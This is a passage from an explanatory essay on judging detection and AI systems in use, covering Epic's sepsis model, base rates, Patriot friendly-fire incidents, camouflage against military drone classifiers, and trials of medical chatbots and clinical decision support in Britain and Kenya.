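In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Some of the researchers from the 2021 study helped to test the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The first version had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 on the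 same visits. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed suspicion of sepsis, the new version had AUCs between 0.80 and 0.90.

Most of the model's alerts were still false. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the cases it could score, which gave predictive values between 13% and 26%. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, but a predictive value of only 20%. Oregon Health & Science University had an AUC of 0.85 and a predictive value of 26%. Sepsis was much more common in Oregon (6.4% of the visits analysed, against 1.8% at MetroHealth). At Oregon's prevalence, the model's sensitivity and specificity at MetroHealth would give a predictive value of about 50%.

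The 60% figure also excludes some patients, just as the retinal studies excluded ungradable photographs. Epic advises against using the model in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Sixty per cent of the remaining cases is 42% of all cases, although doctors may have recognised many of the excluded cases without help.

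Predictive value also depends on what counts as one case. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the new version without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Counting each stay once, they found a predictive value of 14.5%, or six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked each hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, it was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Few of the hours in a hospital stay come shortly before sepsis, so the prevalence per hour is lower than the prevalence per stay. Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to reduce the burden, but in this study silencing them for eight hours lowered the hourly AUC from 0.62 to 0.53. An early false alarm could suppress a later alert that would have been right.

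The Epic Sepsis Model still looks poor in pooled results, with an average AUC of 0.65 in a meta-analysis of studies published up to August 2025, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of the studies covered first-generation models and pointed to the four-system test of the new one. This objection is fair, but the pooled results remain relevant to organisations that still use the old version.

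Epic's separate model for children shows that predictive value can be very low even when alerts are informative. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a study of 166,943 emergency visits, of which 189, about 0.11%, involved sepsis. The model caught 36% of these cases, and 3% of its alerts were right. Those figures imply a likelihood ratio of roughly 27, about the same as the retinal system's. The alerts were far more informative than those of the first adult model at Michigan, but their predictive value was only a quarter as high. The model also missed 64% of the cases, a separate weakness that the rarity of sepsis doesn't explain.

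Rival systems raise many false alarms too. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review, gives a predictive value of about 27% for TREWS, which Johns Hopkins University developed, and 32% to 36% for an early pilot of COMPOSER-LLM, which adds a language model. The figures come from different hospitals, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared TREWS in May 2026. Johns Hopkins claims the system has reduced deaths by nearly 20%, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026). If that is right, a system can save lives even though nearly three-quarters of its alerts are false, presumably because a nurse can check an alert quickly and untreated sepsis is dangerous.

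### When the mix of cases changes

The calculations for MetroHealth and the retinal system assumed that only prevalence changes. In practice, a place with more disease usually has different patients as well. Sensitivity is an average over the kinds of case that a system meets:

Se = w₁ × Se₁ + … + wₖ × Seₖ

Here w₁ is the first kind's share of all cases, Se₁ is the system's sensitivity for that kind, and so on. Suppose software catches 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. If a developer tests it on cases from a specialist clinic, where 80% are severe, the software's overall sensitivity is 88%. In a screening programme where 20% are severe, it is 67%, even though the software's sensitivity for each kind hasn't changed. Specificity is a similar average over people without the disease, some of whom have other conditions that resemble it.

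The Boston data show how large this effect can be. Tuttle and colleagues used one threshold for all ages.

| Age | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% | 14% |

Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, yet alerts were less likely to be right in the oldest group. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed at the youngest group's levels, about 77% of alerts in the oldest group would have been right. Many older patients without sepsis probably have other illnesses that raise their scores.

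The same pattern appears across hospitals. The first Epic model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the second version had lower AUCs at the two specialist centres, where sepsis was most common. A hospital with more sepsis than the study sites may therefore overestimate how well a model will perform there if it relies on the published sensitivity and specificity.

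### Patriot missiles in Iraq

False alarms led to deaths during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot identified missiles using programmed rules about flight profile and other characteristics rather than machine learning, but the same arithmetic applies because Bayes' rule depends only on a system's error rates and the prevalence of real targets.

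The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reports that Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles over 30 days. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in those 30 days, and the board puts the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile. Patriot batteries also fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

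If each sortie counts as one non-target, two mistakes in 41,000 give a specificity of 99.995%. Yet two of the 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, a share the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Had Iraq fired 900 missiles, the same specificity would have meant that 0.2% of engagements were against friendly aircraft. The calculation is rough because some aircraft may never have come near a battery and others may have passed several. The board thought that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very low chance of error could lead a battery to fire on one.

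The board describes Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks. The crew still launched the missile that hit the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) says they had about a minute to decide, and that the Army trained crews to react quickly and trust the system. Their training focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. Like an enriched test set, it therefore did little to prepare them for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

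Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were also too broad. Its programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met the criteria when it began descending towards its base in Kuwait. British investigators thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

Patriot had a second check, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, most likely because its equipment had lost power without warning the crew. The battery didn't have the codes to try another, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The investigators concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft based on its flight path.

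Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane because Iraq's air force was grounded. By Bayes' rule, if there are no hostile aircraft, every alarm about one is false, however high the specificity. But Patriot had classified both aircraft as missiles, so a ban on firing at aeroplanes might not have saved them. The board recommended fixing the identification signals and giving operators more control.

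### Resetting the threshold

Epic was right that each hospital has to balance missed cases against false alarms. Let p be the probability that a case is real, M the harm of missing a real case and F the harm of a false alarm. Raising an alarm does less expected harm than staying silent when

(1 − p) × F < p × M, or p > F / (F + M)

If missing a launcher is 20 times as bad as checking a false alarm, the detector should report anything with more than a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of being a launcher.

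The formula requires the probability in the place of use. A score that developers calibrated on an enriched test set reflects the prevalence in that set. If prevalence changes from π to π′ and nothing else changes, the new threshold s for the old score satisfies

s / (1 − s) = (F / M) × [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − π′) / π′]

Suppose developers calibrated the launcher detector on a set in which half the pictures showed launchers. In the region with 100 launchers among 100,000 objects, the right-hand side is 1/20 × 1 × 999, or about 50, and the threshold rises from 4.8% to 98%. An operator who kept the old threshold would receive reports of objects with as little as about a one in 20,000 chance of being launchers. If a detection led straight to a strike, a false alarm might be as bad as a miss, and the threshold would be 99.9%. Raising the threshold to either level means missing more launchers, and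 a detector that can't separate launchers from other objects well may have no acceptable threshold.

The army also has to know the new prevalence. It can estimate this from the share of objects that the detector flags, q, at a threshold where it knows the sensitivity and specificity:

π′ = [q − (1 − Sp)] / [Se − (1 − Sp)]

In the example, the detector flags 1.089% of objects, so the estimate is 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.1%, which is correct. But when targets are rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can cause a large error in the estimate. If the false-alarm rate in the region were 1.1% instead of the assumed 1%, the estimate would be about 0.2%, twice the true figure.

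When the mix of cases changes as well as their prevalence, a formula based on prevalence alone cannot give the right threshold, so the user needs labelled local cases to set it. The four health systems had all tuned Epic's second model on their own patients, yet the score at which it caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to test the model locally.

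## Opponents who change what the sensor sees

An adversarial shift is a change that an opponent makes to what the sensor sees so that the algorithm fails. For example, a tank crew who want a detector to miss their tank can change how it looks, and they will keep any change that works. Conditions also change in clinics, where a dim room spoils some photographs and a new hospital may have older patients, but no one picks these changes for their effect on the screening software.

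### Average and worst-case error

As before, f(x) is the system's answer for picture x, y is the right answer, and L is the penalty, here 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A test estimates the average error, where E stands for the average over pictures like those in the test set:

average error = E[L(f(x), y)]

Let A be the set of all changes that the opponent can make to the vehicle, such as adding a coat of paint. A also includes making no change. For each a in A, a(x) is the picture of the vehicle after that change.

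worst-case error = max over a in A of E[L(f(a(x)), y)]

The worst-case error rate is how often the system would be wrong if the opponent made the same change to every vehicle and picked, from the changes it could make, the one that caused the most errors. Such a disguise is a covariate shift that the opponent chooses for the damage it does.

Here is an invented test of a vehicle detector.

| Appearance of the vehicle | Share of test pictures | Share found |
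|---|---|---|
| Plain | 94% | 97% |
| Repainted | 3% | 70% |
| Under a net | 2% | 40% |
| Among trees | 1% | 20% |

The detector finds 94% of the vehicles on average. An opponent can reduce that to 40% by putting a net over every vehicle, or to 20%, the worst case, by keeping every vehicle among trees.

A good average does limit the error on common kinds of picture. If a kind makes up a share w of the test, then

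error on that kind ≤ average error / w

If the average error rate is 6%, a kind of case that made up a fifth of the test can have an error rate of at most 30%. For the nets, the formula gives 300%, which sets no limit because an error rate can't exceed 100%. If a countermeasure never appeared in the test, its share w is zero, and the score doesn't measure how the system performs against it.

The opponent's practical options matter as much as the detector. A supply truck has to use the road, so it can't spend the day among trees, and a net may have to come off before the truck moves. If paint is the only option, the worst-case error for trucks is 30%. The opponent also has to discover which changes work, usually by seeing which vehicles survive, so the error in practice will often be between the average and the worst case.

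Developers can measure part of the worst case by testing a system against known countermeasures. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report that draws on dozens of interviews, describes a team in Ukraine's defence ministry that keeps a separate validation set for this. For a particular Russian tank, the set would include pictures of it in other colours, under camouflage, in bushes or behind an anti-drone net. But such a set can contain only countermeasures that somebody has already seen or imagined.

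### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

The best-known demonstration comes from *Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad of soldiers. For six days, Marines walked around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, the engineers challenged the Marines to touch the robot without being detected.

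The system detected none of the eight Marines who tried to evade it. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two others hid under a cardboard box, and Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre that "you could hear them giggling the whole time". Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked.

The Marines needed no money or knowledge of the software to do this. They only had to look unlike a person walking, because the training data consisted almost entirely of walking people. A human guard would probably be more suspicious of a box with laughter coming from it than of a pedestrian.

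The game is weak evidence of how often the system usually failed. Even a system that caught 30% of intruders would miss eight in a row about 6% of the time, and the attempts by Marines who moved in pairs were not independent. The published account gives no detection rate for people who simply walked. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. He argued more broadly that an army's opponents can always come up with something new, even when the training data improves.

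### Striped trucks and hidden tanks

Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks* (Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, June 2026) that Russian forces had painted military vehicles in vivid patterns resembling the "dazzle" camouflage of First World War ships. At the time, Ukraine was increasing its attacks on Russian supply routes with Hornets, American-made drones that use machine vision to home in on vehicles.

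Todd Humphreys, who runs a navigation laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint could work by pushing vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the classifier's training images (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones*, 2026). Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy made a similar point in a report by the Ukrainian news agency УНИАН, *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны*. A classifier learns typical colours, textures and shapes, which for Russian trucks may include dark green paint or the letter Z.

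Humphreys expected any one pattern to work only briefly. Developers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, and the Russians could then change the pattern and force them to retrain it again. A representative of Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, said that Russian forces kept testing new camouflage and that Ukrainian developers kept adapting to it.

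Other analysts doubt that the stripes achieve much. УНИАН also reports the objection that dazzle paint was meant to mislead the optical rangefinders used against large, distant ships, and that machine vision works differently. That is true, but it doesn't answer Humphreys, because a pattern can confuse a classifier simply by being absent from the training data, whatever its original purpose.

The Ukrainian publication Defence Express argues that striped paint on trucks will probably make little difference as long as a human operator chooses the target, and that an operator with a thermal camera may not even notice it. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години* repeats this objection. None of these accounts gives a detection rate for striped trucks, so it is unclear how well the paint works.

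The disagreement arises partly because people and classifiers can be fooled by different things. Bold stripes may hide a truck from a classifier while making it easier for a person to spot. If a drone uses both a classifier and a human operator, the opponent needs a change that fools both, or a way to cut the operator off from the drone's camera.

Ordinary concealment seems to be the bigger problem. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. He said it works well in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open. His company always leaves the final decision to strike to a person. His figure is one manufacturer's estimate, not a test result, though he had little commercial reason to understate what such systems can do.

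An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces made a similar complaint in Euromaidan Press' 2026 article *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. He said AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets in battlefield tests that human pilots could see, even though developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields.

In the same article, Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said his model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. In his demonstration, a percentage appeared above each vehicle and rose to 90% for some in the foreground. These percentages seem to be the model's confidence scores. The Air Force's missile test showed that confidence can stay at 90% when accuracy is far lower, so Hipp's figure doesn't contradict the officer's account.

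Opponents can also add false targets. Both armies in Ukraine use decoys such as inflatable tanks, according to CSIS. If an army puts out 300 decoys beside 100 real launchers, and a detector flags both equally often, at most a quarter of its detections are real. This is closer to a concept shift, because a picture that used to mean "launcher" now usually means "decoy". CSIS says AI software can help detect decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but gives no figures. It also lists decoys and camouflage among the most pressing problems for target recognition.

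### Drones that fly the last kilometre themselves

Despite these problems, AI appears to have made some Ukrainian drones much more effective. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%.

This technology does a narrower job than target recognition. In a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, the pilot found a moving truck on the video feed and flipped a switch, and the drone took over. One algorithm tracked the truck while another controlled the flight. The pilot had already chosen the target, so the software only had to keep following it. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* says that such systems fly the last 100 to 1,000 metres.

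Much of the benefit of automatic lock-on comes from defeating another countermeasure, jamming. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut a drone's radio link within about 200 to 300 metres. A pilot therefore loses control just before impact, but a drone that locks on from further away can finish the attack without the link. Because jamming creates a worst case for the pilot too, a fair comparison between a person and an algorithm has to let the opponent interfere with both.

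The success rates came from people in the Ukrainian armed forces and in companies, some of which sell these systems. CSIS says several interviewees from different organisations agreed on the rates, but it doesn't give the number of missions or compare similar crews attacking similar targets. The size of the gain also depends on the pilot. The report puts highly skilled pilots at 30–50%, so a rate of 70–80% is 1.4 to 2.7 times as high as theirs. A "success" means hitting any part of a tank or trench, not necessarily the most vulnerable part.

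Matviyuk's estimate and these figures are compatible because they describe different steps:

chance of a hit = chance of finding the target × chance of hitting it after lock-on

Suppose a drone with AI guidance hits 75% of the targets it locks on to. If automatic recognition finds 45% of the targets, the drone hits 34% of them. If a pilot finds 80%, the drone hits 60%. Concealment mostly affects how many targets are found, and jamming mostly affects how many of those are hit, so an army can gain a lot from AI guidance while still relying on people to find the enemy.

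Claims about recognition range are hard to reconcile. CSIS says the range has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions, but names no source for these figures. One company in the report, ZIR System, also claims to lock on from 1 kilometre. But a Ukrainian manufacturer quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) said the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

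Different cameras could explain much of this. With the same lens and sensor, a vehicle covers a quarter as many pixels at 1 kilometre as at 500 metres, and a sixteenth as many at 2 kilometres. An AI programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that detection becomes much less reliable when the target covers only a few pixels. Doubling the camera's resolution in each direction would double the range at which a vehicle covers a given number of pixels, but good cameras are expensive to put on drones that are used only once.

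The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, found in June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. One manufacturer, who had tested machine vision for almost two years, called the technology "raw" and said it had trouble following moving targets. Footage from early 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock on to an armoured vehicle, then veer off at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Both armies had turned to drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, a much simpler way to avoid jamming.

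The institute's judgement about scale is out of date, because use has grown a great deal since then. Of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024, about 10,000 definitely had AI guidance. In the summer of 2026, it launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, according to 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink чи маркетинг*. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use The Fourth Law's drone, whose software takes over for the last 500 metres.

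Its doubts about recognition have held up better. Kateryna Stepanenko, a researcher at the institute, told Euromaidan Press in 2026 that both sides increasingly use machine vision but still lack automatic decision-making. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (December 2026) reported a similar assessment from the analyst Rob Lee, who said Russia was using AI-equipped drones against Kyiv and Zaporizhzhia but that automatic target recognition still made a significant number of errors.

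### The dispute over the HX-2

The HX-2 is an attack drone with a range of up to 100 kilometres, made by the German company Helsing. When the company unveiled it in December 2024, it said the drone was resistant to jamming and could find targets with AI. Press reports about its first months in Ukraine were much less favourable.

Geekweek's Polish article *Niemieckie drony HX-2 są do bani?* relays a report by the German newspaper WELT that the HX-2 drone hit its target in 5 of 14 attempts. WELT cited a document that the Ukrainian armed forces gave to the German defence ministry. The reported causes of the failures were an unstable video link, limited automatic target detection and awkward touchscreen controls, rather than Russian air defences.

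Bloomberg had earlier described problems with launches and jamming. According to Forsal's *Niemiecki startup pod ścianą. Nowy dron oblał testy w Ukrainie*, Bloomberg cited an internal German ministry document from November 2025 and said the drones lacked some of the planned AI functions. Germany, which was paying for the drones, had paused further orders. Neither the German nor the Ukrainian defence ministry confirmed the document's contents. Helsing said it knew of no such document and rejected most of the findings, including the high rate of failed launches.

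The company also argued that the front-line sample was too small. *Türkiye'den TB2 SİHA almaları gündeme gelmişti! Kendi İHA'ları resmen çuvalladı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit, quotes it as saying that Ukraine had used only a "low double-digit number" of HX-2s in combat, while tests elsewhere had produced hit rates close to 100%.

| Setting | Result | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
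| Ukrainian front, by early 2026 | 5 hits in 14 attempts | Ukrainian military document, via WELT |
| Tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya | Close to 100% | Helsing |
| Trials in Portugal, September–October 2026 | 100% | Helsing |
| German live-fire trials, November 2026 | Passed, no rate published | German procurement office |

Helsing is right that 14 attempts can't establish the drone's hit rate, since five hits are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 65%. But the sample is large enough to show that the test results did not carry over to those missions. If the drone had a 90% chance of hitting on each attempt, the chance of five or fewer hits in 14 would be about 1 in 800,000. Even at 70% per attempt, it would be less than 1%. These calculations assume that the attempts were independent. If a single fault, such as a bad video link, ruined several of them, the evidence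 is weaker, and Helsing could have fixed the fault since.

The drone may well have improved. In October 2026, *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) cited an unnamed industry source who said that demand was growing among Ukrainian units and that they had flown thousands of missions with the drone since October 2025. This fits the earlier "low double-digit number" only if nearly all of those missions came later. The source gave no hit rate, and Defense Express warned, according to 24 Канал, that outsiders can hardly verify the claims. The trials in Portugal included moving targets and jammed satellite navigation, so they were closer to combat than a test on an undisturbed range.

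Höller (2026) reports in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* that the German military fired the HX-2 and a rival drone at designated targets in the week of 9 November, and both passed. The procurement office did not disclose the number of shots or the success rates. The trials covered the approach to the target and the effect of the warhead, but not the search for a hidden vehicle. Neither drone had completed qualification, but Germany planned first deliveries before the end of the year.

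### Countermeasures against retraining

Each side can respond to the other, so a hit rate measured on one day may not last. Suppose that a drone hits 75% of its targets when its software knows the enemy's current countermeasures and 35% when it meets a new one. The enemy introduces a new countermeasure every 30 days, and developers need 10 days to retrain the software. The drone then spends 10 days of each cycle at 35% and 20 days at 75%:

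average hit rate = (10 × 35% + 20 × 75%) / 30 = 62%

More generally, let h₁ be the higher rate, h₀ the lower one, R the retraining time and T the time between countermeasures. As long as R is no longer than T,

average hit rate = h₁ − (R/T) × (h₁ − h₀)

| New countermeasure every | Retraining takes 10 days | Retraining takes 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 62% | 68% |
| 15 days | 48% | 62% |
| 10 days | 35% | 55% |

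Only the ratio of the retraining time R to the enemy's adaptation time T matters, so halving R offsets an enemy who adapts twice as fast. If retraining takes as long as the enemy needs to adapt again, the software never catches up. With R at 10 days and T at 30, improving h₁ from 75% to 80% raises the average by only about three points, half as much as cutting R to five days would.

These numbers are invented, but there is some evidence on how fast models can be retrained. Zvook is a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects aircraft and drones. According to CSIS, its team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new weapon, and then updates all the stations remotely. Ukrainian developers also favour small models because they are quicker to retrain, and often adapt them to one type of drone or one part of the front. Pictures of new camouflage may take longer to collect than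 sounds, because developers need many examples and the drones that should supply them are missing some of the camouflaged vehicles.

The model underestimates the hit rate by having every vehicle get the new countermeasure on the same day. An army has to paint or cover its trucks one by one, and if only half of them have the countermeasure during the retraining period, the average hit rate is 68% instead of 62%. The model also has retraining always restore the full 75%, which can make its estimate too high. A net that hides most of a vehicle leaves less for any camera to see, and new training pictures can't bring back the missing part.

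The result of a single test would depend on when it was run. The drone's hit rate would be 35% on day 5 of the cycle and 75% on day 20, with no change to its hardware. The enemy can also choose when to start a new cycle. An army that saves a countermeasure for the first day of an offensive would face a 35% hit rate for the next ten days, and the defenders would gain little from a good monthly average if they had already lost the battle.

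## How people use the system's output

Ordinary users can spoil a system's input by accident, as an opponent does on purpose. For example, they might leave out a symptom when they describe an illness to a chatbot. They can also disbelieve a correct answer or act on a wrong one. A test of the model alone misses these errors because the tester writes the input and nobody has to act on the output.

The simple chain of coverage, accuracy and user action left out users who overrule a wrong answer. For a system that always answers, adding them gives

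chance of the right action = a × r + (1 − a) × s

The chance that a user does the right thing is ar + (1 − a)s, where a is the share of the system's answers that are right, and r and s are the chances that the user does the right thing after a right answer and a wrong one. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, but its users do the right thing after only 60% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, they do the right thing 57.5% of the time. With a chatbot that is right only 80% of the time, the figure is 82% if users do the right thing after 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. A test of the models alone would rank the first chatbot higher. The user also affects a, which falls if the user leaves out information the chatbot needs.

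### The Oxford chatbot trial

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran the randomised trial of medical chatbots that Raman and colleagues broke down into steps. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain, each with symptoms, medical history and details of the patient's life. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that 1,298 people in Britain took part. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control group that used its usual resources, mostly internet searches. Participants had to work out what the condition might be and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home.

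| | Condition identified | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual resources | No worse than with a model | No worse than with a model |

A model that could name the condition 95% of the time was therefore no more use to these people than a search engine. The second column also shows that the models, even when given the whole case, chose the right course of action only 56% of the time, a weakness that has nothing to do with users. Someone with a sudden headache needs to know whether to go to hospital more than they need the name of the disease, so the 95% figure was a poor guide to the models' usefulness.

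Much of the loss came after the chatbot had given the right answer. According to Raman and colleagues, the chatbots named the right condition in 64% of conversations. Even if every participant who identified the condition got it from the chatbot, participants still missed it in nearly half of the conversations where the chatbot had named it. One explanation, from the University of Oxford (2026), is that the replies often mixed good and poor recommendations, and participants couldn't tell which to follow. Some users misunderstood the advice or ignored it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026).

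The rest of the loss came earlier in the conversation. Participants had all the facts on the page but often didn't know which ones the chatbot needed. The researchers read about 30 conversations closely and found incomplete or wrong information from users and misleading replies from the models. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, describes two participants given the same scenario, a bleed on the brain. Both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote of the "worst headache ever" and got the correct advice to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot recommended lying down in a dark room.

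CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that users appeared to be responsible for about half of the mistakes. The headache case shows how hard it is to divide the blame. The second participant left out a medically important detail, but a doctor would probably have asked how bad the headache was and how suddenly it had started.

The trial has drawn two good objections. Ethan Goh, a researcher at Stanford University, told CNA that people may talk differently about their own health than about a made-up case. This could shift the results in either direction, since real patients know their symptoms better but don't have them written out by a doctor. OpenAI replied that its current models are much better at health questions than the one in the trial, which it has retired. That is plausible, but better medical knowledge could add at most five points to a score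 of 95%. A new model would have to improve results mainly by asking better questions and giving clearer advice, and only another trial with users could show whether it does.

### What a medical benchmark assumes

Raman and colleagues argue that the designers of health benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) rely on two types of unstated assumptions. Task assumptions are about the conversation, for instance that the questions read like those of real patients, or that one message contains everything the model needs. Outcome assumptions are about what happens after the model answers, for instance that its answer is the final decision, or that whatever the test measures, such as clinicians' opinion of the advice, is a good substitute for measuring patients' health.

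Task assumptions and outcome assumptions require different evidence. A developer can check a task assumption by comparing real conversations with the benchmark, and can write a better benchmark if they differ. Conversations alone cannot settle an outcome assumption, because the evidence is in what people do afterwards. Raman and colleagues estimate that even a perfect set of test conversations would have left about half of the gap in the Oxford trial unexplained.

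Some researchers propose that every benchmark come with a card that lists its assumptions. A hospital could compare the card with its own plans, check the task assumptions cheaply with a small sample of conversations, and save expensive trials for the outcome assumptions that matter most. The proposal is sensible, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether such cards help, and that some assumptions don't fit neatly into either the task or the outcome type.

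### Advice to clinicians in Nairobi

A large study in Kenya suggests that trained users can do better than the public. Penda Health is a network of clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, treat most patients. Its AI Consult software sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can disregard the advice.

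In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Half of the clinicians at each clinic, chosen at random, could see the software's alerts. For the others, the software ran with its alerts hidden, so the researchers knew what it would have flagged. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the software.

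Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is a worthwhile gain, but the published figures imply that raters still found treatment errors in about 49% of visits, down from about 57%.

At first the tool had much less effect than it did later. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda's staff looked at the alerts and judged them generally good, so the advice wasn't the main problem. The software had become slow when many clinicians used it at once, and some clinicians wrote their notes only after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda made the software faster, coached the clinicians and showed them how their use of the alerts compared with their colleagues'. After these changes, the share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20%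 among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest.

Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool in the first month and 13% lower afterwards, with the same language model throughout. The margins of error overlap, so the true difference between the two periods could be smaller. Visits were also longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

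OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, helped to write it and selected the raters. Two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their disagreement would add noise but is unlikely to favour either group, because the raters didn't know who had used the tool.

### Better notes without healthier patients

A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study those who used it were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. When an answer is missing from a note, a rater can't tell whether the clinician never asked the question or just didn't write the answer down. The doctors' ratings showed a 13% reduction in treatment errors, while ratings by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, showed a 22% reduction. Korom and colleagues suggest that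 GPT-4.1's figure may be higher because a language model had also guided the writing of the notes.

Patients reported little difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call.

A 2026 randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, used patients' health as its main measure. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics, where 52 clinical officers had the AI tool and 51 did not. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the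 range of uncertainty ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A benefit is therefore possible but not established. Because treatment rarely failed in either group, a benefit of the estimated size would mean around five fewer failures per 1,000 patients.

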